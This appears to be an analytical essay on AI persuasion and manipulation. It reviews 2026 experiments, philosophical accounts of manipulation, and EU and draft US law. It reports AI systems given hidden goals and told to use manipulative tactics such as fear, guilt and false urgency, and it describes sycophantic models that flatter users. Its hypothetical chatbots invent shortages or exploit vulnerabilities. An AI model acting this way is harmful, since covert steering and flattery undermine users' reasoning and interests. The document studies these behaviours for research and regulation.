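An experiment that compares a persuasive conversation with no persuasion measures the combined effect of the conversation and the one-sided information in it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, used a stricter comparison. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About a third of them, the comparison group, turned over cards that mostly favoured one option. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to favour one option.

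Both versions of the AI had a hidden goal. The version with explicit steering was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the other was instructed not to deceive people or invent information. The researchers define manipulative tactics as ways of getting around a person's ability to reason. They looked for eight of these, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

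In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a proposal. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a riskier one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers recorded whether people who started out neutral or on the favoured side became more convinced, and whether those on the other side switched.

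Participants then had two chances to act. They could sign a petition or ask to see a financial or health adviser. They could also put up part of a bonus payment, by donating it to a campaign group, investing it according to their own plan or spending it on a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants learned this only afterwards. The results for the AI, compared with the cards, were:

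| | Belief strengthened | Belief reversed | Agreed to act | Put up money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with both versions | More often with both versions | More often with both versions | No detectable difference |
| Finance | More often with both, and most with explicit steering | More often with both versions | No detectable difference | More often with both versions |
| Health | Less often without explicit steering | More often with explicit steering | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

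The AI got more people to put up money only in finance, where they could double their stake or lose half of it. In the other two subjects, they had to give the money up. It may be easier to make people confident in an investment than to make them willing to part with money.

The weak results in health may reflect the cards as much as the AI. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they were more persuasive than the cards in the other subjects. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable when discussing health. Different cards could have changed the ranking of the three subjects.

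More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, at least one of the eight tactics appeared in 30.3% of the AI's responses with explicit steering and 8.8% without it, but the two versions had indistinguishable effects on policy beliefs and actions. People changed less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups. These correlations don't prove that appealing to fear backfires, because the AI may have done so when someone was already resisting. Explicit steering did have more effect on some beliefs in finance and health, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations.

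Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to agree to act and to put up money in the policy and health studies, even though their beliefs strengthened less often.

### Changing minds and prompting action

People can act differently without much change in belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

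The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition differed from those that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero across 15 versions in the first study and eight in the second. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for winning signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7.

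With only eight strategies and such similar figures, the correlation is hard to estimate, so a weak relationship remains possible. A further analysis suggests why the effects on attitudes and signatures could be unrelated. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons has little room to become more convinced, but may never have been asked to sign a petition.

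### Two donation experiments

The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI can get people to give money away. In the first, part of the research with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. Compared with people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI, those who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The 18 canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They had to type every message from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done in person.

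The second experiment found no such effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and the differences could be due to chance.

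The experiments differed in several ways that could matter:

| | Save the Children | Against Malaria Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's goal | Raise donations | Give advice |
| AI's instructions | Present facts about what a donation achieves | Discuss only this decision |
| Human comparison | Professional canvassers | Other participants |
| Did people know who they were talking to? | Not told | Told |
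| Money at stake | £1 bonus | £97 if they won |
| Control group | Neutral conversation with an AI | No conversation |
| AI's effect on the share donated | +21 percentage points | −5 points, possibly chance |

The lottery experiment was much smaller, with about 420 people making decisions, but its size doesn't explain the disagreement. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI advice of about £10 less to £1 more, which excludes a rise of 21 percentage points (about £20).

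The control groups probably don't explain it either, since neither heard a case for giving. People may find it easier to give up 21 pence than £20, although the £97 was only a possible prize. Some participants in the lottery experiment might also have discounted advice because they knew it came from an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

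The most likely explanation is the AI's goal. The amounts ChatGPT suggested in the lottery experiment averaged £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to what the user wanted. Claude, by contrast, had instructions to raise donations whatever the user said.

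ChatGPT wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers and more often shared facts about the charity, but donations did not rise, so more facts were evidently not enough. To confirm that the goal made the difference, researchers would have to give the same AI both sets of instructions, with the same charity and the same money at stake. The lottery experiment suggests that people's ratings of an adviser are an unreliable measure of its influence.

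### Advisers that agree with the user

An AI with no goal of its own may still affect decisions through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In the lottery experiment, ChatGPT affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. The worry is that such an adviser will push people further in whatever direction they already lean.

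*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how talking to an AI affects decisions, using 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest, how much to share with a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. For each of ten decisions, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes. The AI was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning.

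Even so, the conversations moved people's choices towards the middle. Without AI, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. Conversation reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to grow. On tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the AI.

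An agreeable adviser can have this effect if people have already thought of most of the arguments on their own side. Suppose a woman who is inclined to share generously has thought of 80% of the arguments for sharing but only 30% of those against. If 62 of the AI's 100 points support sharing, about 12 of those will be new to her, along with about 27 of the 38 that oppose it. Most of what she learns therefore counts against her plan, even though most of the AI's points support it.

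The same reasoning suggests that a more sycophantic AI should have less of this effect. If 77 of the 100 points supported her, she would hear about 15 new arguments for sharing and 16 against, which would roughly cancel out. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested an AI instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised were supportive. It had no detectable effect on the gap. It made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary AI did, but seems to have reduced their errors less.

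Sycophancy looks more harmful in personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one less ready to take their side. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers recorded stated intentions and did not follow up on what people did.

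The two experiments answer different questions. Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI, so part of the difference could come from the less sycophantic AI making people doubt themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group, but none of their tasks was a private quarrel. In a quarrel, the AI hears only the user's account. It can still suggest how the other person might see things, but the sycophantic AI did this less often. Someone in a quarrel may therefore receive little except praise, unlike the woman in the sharing example, who also received opposing arguments.

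Other results are mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard models did not change attitudes to four polarised political issues, but deliberately sycophantic or critical models sometimes did. They also cite Batista and Griffiths, who found in a classic reasoning puzzle that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

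If companies train models to please users, users' preferences could make sycophancy more common. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings could be true if people like roughly the amount of agreement that current models provide. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, while Conlon and Schwardmann's was much more sycophantic than those models.

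Agreement may also make people less suspicious. In the lottery experiment, people who thought their adviser was more sycophantic also thought it was less manipulative, whether the adviser was human or AI.

### How long the effects last

Researchers have mostly measured changes in belief within minutes of a conversation. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

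Less was left after a longer interval. In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI with debaters and canvassers asked 2,782 of their participants about the same political issues again, five to ten months after the conversations. These were the average effects on the people who responded:

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
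| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero |

The AI's advantage over human persuaders had shrunk from more than five points to 1.5. When participants in the Save the Children experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any increase in giving among those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser, compared with the control group.

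A temporary change can still have lasting results if someone makes a decision before it fades. A charity keeps the first donation, and signatures stay on a petition. A persuader who cares about a single vote or sale needs the effect to last only until the person votes or buys.

People who consult a chatbot regularly may hear the same argument again before its first effect has worn off. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one. The total change would be 10 points after the first conversation and 14 after the second, and would eventually level off at about 17. This assumes that every conversation shifts opinion as much as the first, which is unlikely once a person has heard the best arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. They also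 note that their participants were paid, and that people may be much less willing to spend 14 minutes discussing politics with an AI in their own time.

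## When influence becomes manipulation

A chatbot that moves someone's opinion by ten points may have given her good reasons or played on her fears, and the size of the shift doesn't show which. People who call influence manipulation usually object to how it worked, not only to its effect. Philosophers disagree about what makes the method wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts with tactics that many people would call manipulative, such as guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement, then reviews attempts to say what they have in common.

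### Four accounts and their hardest cases

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason covers either too little or too much. Taken literally, the definition applies only when the person's own thinking plays no part in the resulting behaviour, as people imagine happens with subliminal advertising. That excludes most everyday manipulation, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has thought about it and decided that she would feel terrible if she refused. Read more loosely, the definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, including a graphic warning about smoking or a good suit at a job interview.

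Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In a fuller version, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, the manipulator also intends to exploit weaknesses in the target's decision-making. AI researchers often use this account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The hardest case for this account is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, raise the same problem with guilt trips, and treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but not a definition.

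In Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it stays on something that hardly matters to the choice. This explains what is wrong with deceiving someone or making them feel excessive guilt, but open pressure is again hard to explain. In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that pressure works through a different mistake, in which the person gives in against her own better judgement. But a parent who gives in and buys a phone because she decides a quiet month is worth the price has made no obvious mistake.

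Michael Klenk's 2022 account instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A manipulator uses a method because it works and disregards whether it shows the other person any reason to do what he wants. A teenager who nags for a phone fits this definition, because he would nag just as hard for a bad one. But the definition also fits job applicants who wear a good suit, since they seldom ask themselves whether their clothes reveal anything about their work, and few people would call them manipulators.

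Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, none of them essential, that actions share to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people should identify the feature that bothers them and ask whether it is objectionable. Anyone designing or regulating an AI adviser can do this without an agreed definition.

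### Deception, coercion and nudging

A person deceives someone when he intends her to believe something he thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also work through feelings or habits. He can also manipulate someone without lying. For example, he could try to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling her about several real, recent crashes.

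Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, whereas manipulation affects how she reasons. A robbery victim who hands over her wallet is coerced, but her reasoning is sound. Carroll and colleagues point out that a search tool could have coercive power over someone who relied on it to find her options, if it hid some of them to serve its own objectives.

Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing what they cost. For example, a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate will persuade more patients than one who says that it has a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to choose some wording, but that doesn't make every choice of wording acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers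 can't help bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an AI adviser has to put some option first, but its developer still needs a good reason for the order.

### Wrong in the process and harmful in the outcome

A chatbot that invents a shortage to sell a laptop treats the customer badly even if the laptop is the best one for her. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm. They call a bad result, such as ending up with a laptop that breaks within a week, outcome harm, and it can follow even from an honest and complete recommendation. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm because it tries to get around a person's ability to reason. It causes outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person.

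It is less obvious why the process matters if nobody ends up worse off. A common answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. But suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend uses a guilt trip to stop her from going back. The guilt trip supports her own decision. Most people would probably excuse the friend but still think an honest approach would have been better. If so, the fact that an act is manipulative counts against it, even when other reasons outweigh that fact and the act serves autonomy overall. Sophie Gibert disagrees, arguing that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

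Outcome harm is also difficult to judge because the answer depends on what researchers compare the outcome with. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. For a system that recommends videos, "without it" could mean a random selection, a competitor's system or no platform at all. In the case of the seller who used the three-in-seven rule, buyers lost nothing on average compared with having no advice, but they lost $30 each compared with having honest advice.

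### Five test cases

The accounts give different verdicts on ordinary uses of AI:

- **Favourable facts.** A shop's chatbot tells a customer only true things about an expensive laptop, and only good ones.
- **Fluent error.** A medical AI gives a student a convincing explanation for the wrong drug, although nobody intended it to mislead.
- **Labelled advertisement.** A chatbot's answer includes an advertisement with a clear label and a picture of relaxed, successful people, and it still sells the product.
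- **Withheld detail.** A lender shows its loan officers only whether an applicant's chance of repaying is above 50%, because they misuse the exact figure.
- **Same pitch.** A sales chatbot works up excitement about whichever of two laptops is in stock, the better one or the worse one.

The table takes "bypasses reason" literally and assumes that the customer can recognise a sales pitch.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
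|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts | No | Yes, unless she knows how the chatbot chooses facts | Yes, if the shop wants her to overrate the laptop | Yes |
| Fluent error | No | No | No, because nobody intended it | Yes, if the developer took no care |
| Labelled advertisement | Only if the picture works without any thought | Probably not | Yes, if it creates a misleading association | Usually |
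| Withheld detail | No | No, if the lender explains the display | No | No |
| Same pitch | No | No | Perhaps only for the worse laptop | Yes, for both |

When a shop presents only favourable facts, a sceptical customer who treats missing facts as bad news may still end up with an accurate view of the laptop. The shop has then failed to manipulate her, though on Noggle's account it has tried. A salesman who sincerely believes that the laptop is the best on the market is harder to classify. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer, who must intend the fault. On that reading, the sincere salesman isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, under which he may be manipulating the customer despite his sincerity.

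A reader can learn from an advertisement's label that someone paid for it, but not how the picture affects her. Whether that influence is hidden depends on what she must know for it to count as open. In an early version of the hidden-influence account, from 1981, the political theorist Alan Ware required only that the target not know or understand how someone is influencing her. By that standard, an advertisement could be manipulative despite its label.

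Withholding a detail is easy to defend when the lender and its loan officers want the same thing, but harder when they don't. The financial adviser described earlier withheld facts to steer an investor away from volatile stocks because she disagreed with his focus on short-term returns. His beliefs were accurate but incomplete, and the reasons she had considered carefully supported a goal he didn't share. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating people even for their own good imposes an end on them, because it doesn't leave them free to choose whether and how to pursue their goals. The investor has a stronger complaint because the adviser steered him toward a goal that wasn't his.

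Noggle's and Klenk's accounts differ on the two laptops. For Noggle, the customer's mental state may be faulty only when the laptop is the worse one, since excitement may suit the better one. For Klenk, the seller is equally careless in both cases, because he would have used the same pitch whatever he was selling. Like an explanation that would be just as fluent if it were wrong, the pitch is no evidence of quality, so a customer who buys the better laptop because of it has been lucky.

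An auditor could also test for this kind of indifference by having the same chatbot pitch each laptop in turn and comparing the two pitches. If the chatbot praises both equally and mentions the faults of neither, that is some evidence of indifference, even if the auditor doesn't know what anyone intended.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

The case of the fluent error turns on intention. A company could defend itself with this argument:

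1. Manipulation requires an intention to influence someone by evading or impairing her reasoning.
2. An AI system has no intentions.
3. So an AI system can't manipulate anyone.
4. If no human intended the influence either, nobody manipulated the user.
5. So nobody is to blame for it.

The premise that manipulation requires intent is doubtful even for people. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate others if he aims to get his way and is reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who give her too little attention. Part of her wants them to feel guilty, and they do, but she doesn't consciously intend it. Young children also manipulate their parents, probably without the complicated intentions that some theories require.

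Premise 2 depends on what counts as an intention. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends to do something if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. Under one of several proposed tests they report, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it and benefited from it. Researchers often can't establish what a language model foresees, so a test of its behaviour may be more practical. For example, a sales chatbot might warn a customer that stock is low, and she might reply that she is in no hurry. If the chatbot then tries flattery, followed by appeals to pity, and keeps using whatever moves her towards a purchase, its behaviour looks more intentional.

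Another reply leaves intentions aside and looks at what training rewards. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. They analyse incentives with diagrams that trace how a system's actions affect its reward. For a chatbot that earns a reward for each sale, the diagram would be:

message → customer's belief → purchase → reward

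The chatbot's message affects its reward through what the customer believes, so the chatbot has an incentive to change that belief regardless of what is true. The small language model that Cheng and You trained to persuade had this kind of incentive.

But an incentive to influence people isn't enough to make a system manipulative. A mathematics tutor that earns a reward when its students do well on tests has the same kind of diagram, with "understanding" in place of "belief", and its purpose is to change what students understand. An incentive isn't necessary either. A language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating novels, without any reward for it. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat incentives as one of four things to examine, along with intent, covertness and harm, and they don't settle on a single definition.

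Incentives are still useful because a developer can change them. The shop could reward its chatbot for customers who are satisfied a year later, which would remove the benefit of selling them the wrong laptop. But this would create a new risk that the chatbot satisfies customers by changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system with a long time horizon has more opportunities to manipulate.

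The last step is the weakest. Even if manipulation requires a human intention and nobody had one, people are often responsible for harm they didn't intend. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those systems become. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could connect a chatbot's behaviour to people by looking at the designer's intention, or by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence cases. Both tests could also apply to a deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. If a developer trains a model to maximise sales and a shop instructs it to push one brand, both have contributed to how it behaves.

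What developers can foresee also changes with the evidence. Before anyone had measured the effect of fluent explanations, a developer could fairly say it hadn't expected them to make wrong advice more harmful. Experiments have now shown this effect in medical students, so that excuse is weaker for a company that adds such explanations today without checking what they do.

### Whether superior knowledge creates a duty of loyalty

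A ban on manipulation would still let an adviser steer people openly towards what suits the adviser. Some people want more than that from a system they depend on. A doctor has to put the patient's interests first, and a trustee, who manages property for someone else, may not profit from it without permission. The argument for extending this duty of loyalty to AI advisers runs as follows:

1. An AI adviser often knows much more than the user, who can't check its advice.
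2. The user relies on the advice for decisions that matter to her.
3. Anyone whose superior knowledge a person relies on in this way must act in her interest, as a doctor or trustee must.
4. So the company behind an AI adviser must make it act in the user's interest.

Premise 1 holds only for some questions, because some advice is easy to check and users have private information. Premise 2 also holds to varying degrees. For example, a customer who asks a shop's chatbot about opening hours has entrusted it with very little.

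Premise 3 is too strong. A used-car dealer knows more about his cars than any buyer does, and many buyers can't check what he says. They expect him not to lie, but they don't expect him to look after their interests. A doctor's duty comes both from her knowledge and from the role she has taken on of acting for the patient, who answers personal questions and accepts risky treatment on that understanding. Patricia Greenspan similarly argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary from one relationship to another.

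A defender can repair the premise by adding that the adviser has invited the user's trust, but the conclusion then covers fewer systems. A company that markets a personal assistant, encourages people to tell it about their health and money, and presents its answers as personal advice has invited something like the trust patients place in a doctor, while a shop that puts its name on a chatbot has invited less. So it matters what users reasonably took the system to be, and a company can't settle that with a sentence in its terms of service if the rest of the product suggests the opposite.

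Loyalty would rule out some conduct that isn't manipulative on any of the four accounts. A loyal assistant couldn't recommend a worse laptop because the manufacturer paid a commission, even if it disclosed the payment and made an honest case. Practice Fusion's arrangement with an opioid company would have been disloyal even if every prompt had been medically accurate, because Practice Fusion sold influence over decisions doctors made for their patients.

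A duty of loyalty would also create problems. A loyal adviser has to decide what is good for the user, and the adviser who kept facts from the investor thought she was being loyal. If loyalty instead means serving the goals a person states, a loyal adviser should have helped him buy volatile stocks. The user also isn't always the person with the most at stake. A loan officer's system could be fully loyal to the lender and do nothing for the applicant.

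### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Somebody must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. And the decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

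Under the guidelines, a system can manipulate people "purposefully" even if no human intends it to. It can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data, a point for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues, or if it learned to win approval from the people who rated its answers by manipulating them. One example in the guidelines is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them to exercise without rest or water. If a user could foreseeably have a heart attack and the provider took no suitable precautions, the system is illegal even though the provider only wanted people to be healthy. Incidental manipulation isn't banned if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

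Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. Authorities normally judge a technique by its likely effect on an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider its effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find such decisions harder. The guidelines give the example of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Loneliness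 is not a listed vulnerability, since anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits it may break Article 5(1)(a).

Unlike the Act's high-risk duties, these prohibitions already apply. They took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions aren't binding, according to its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

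### The draft US bill on AI advertising

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, concerns money rather than harm. The draft is dated 11 August 2026 and lists Representative Seth Magaziner as its sponsor, but the bill number and committee are blank. If enacted, it would take effect 12 months later.

The bill would apply to organisations that offer consumers a chatbot or AI search tool with more than 50,000 monthly users. They would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement had influenced an answer, including when it led the system to rank a brand higher or leave one out of general advice. They would also have to disclose when a third party had paid for the instructions or training data behind the answer. The notice would have to appear with or before the content, in plain language, and state the kind of arrangement. Users could also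 ask whether payment had influenced any answer in the conversation.

Companies could not present sponsored content as the AI's own "organic" reasoning, or instruct a system to deny a commercial relationship when a user asked directly. The Federal Trade Commission and the states could enforce these rules. A person injured by a violation could sue for her actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the award if the violation was deliberate.

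### Which cases the two laws would reach

| Case | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Draft US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts | Only if significant harm is likely | Disclosure, if someone paid for the selection |
| Fluent error | Uncertain in health care | No |
| Labelled advertisement | Probably not | Legal if the label meets the bill's standard |
| Withheld detail | No | No |
| Same pitch | At most for the worse laptop | Same duty for both laptops, if someone paid |

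EU law is least clear about the fluent error. According to the guidelines, a system that incidentally produces false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and the system isn't used in a sensitive area. Health is one of the sensitive areas listed. The harm would fall on a patient rather than the student who read the explanation, but Article 5(1)(a) also covers harm to other people.

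A label would help the advertiser under both laws. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, and the law firm Wiggin lists transparency and the user's consent among the factors that separate persuasion from manipulation. A label isn't a complete defence, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The US bill has no equivalent rule, so if the label is clear, it doesn't matter how well the advertisement works.

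Because the EU ban depends on harm, the same sales pitch could be illegal for one product and legal for another. An objective version of Noggle's account would also treat the two cases differently. The US bill would treat them alike. It would probably not have covered Practice Fusion, whose software was for doctors, not consumers.

Neither law would do much about a shop whose own chatbot uses favourable facts to get each customer to overspend by $100. No third party has paid for the advice, so the US bill probably wouldn't apply. A million customers would lose $100 million in total, but the EU guidelines require a significant effect on each individual. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices fits better. Under that directive, even accurate information can be misleading, and an authority only has to show that the practice is likely to affect what an average consumer decides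 to buy.
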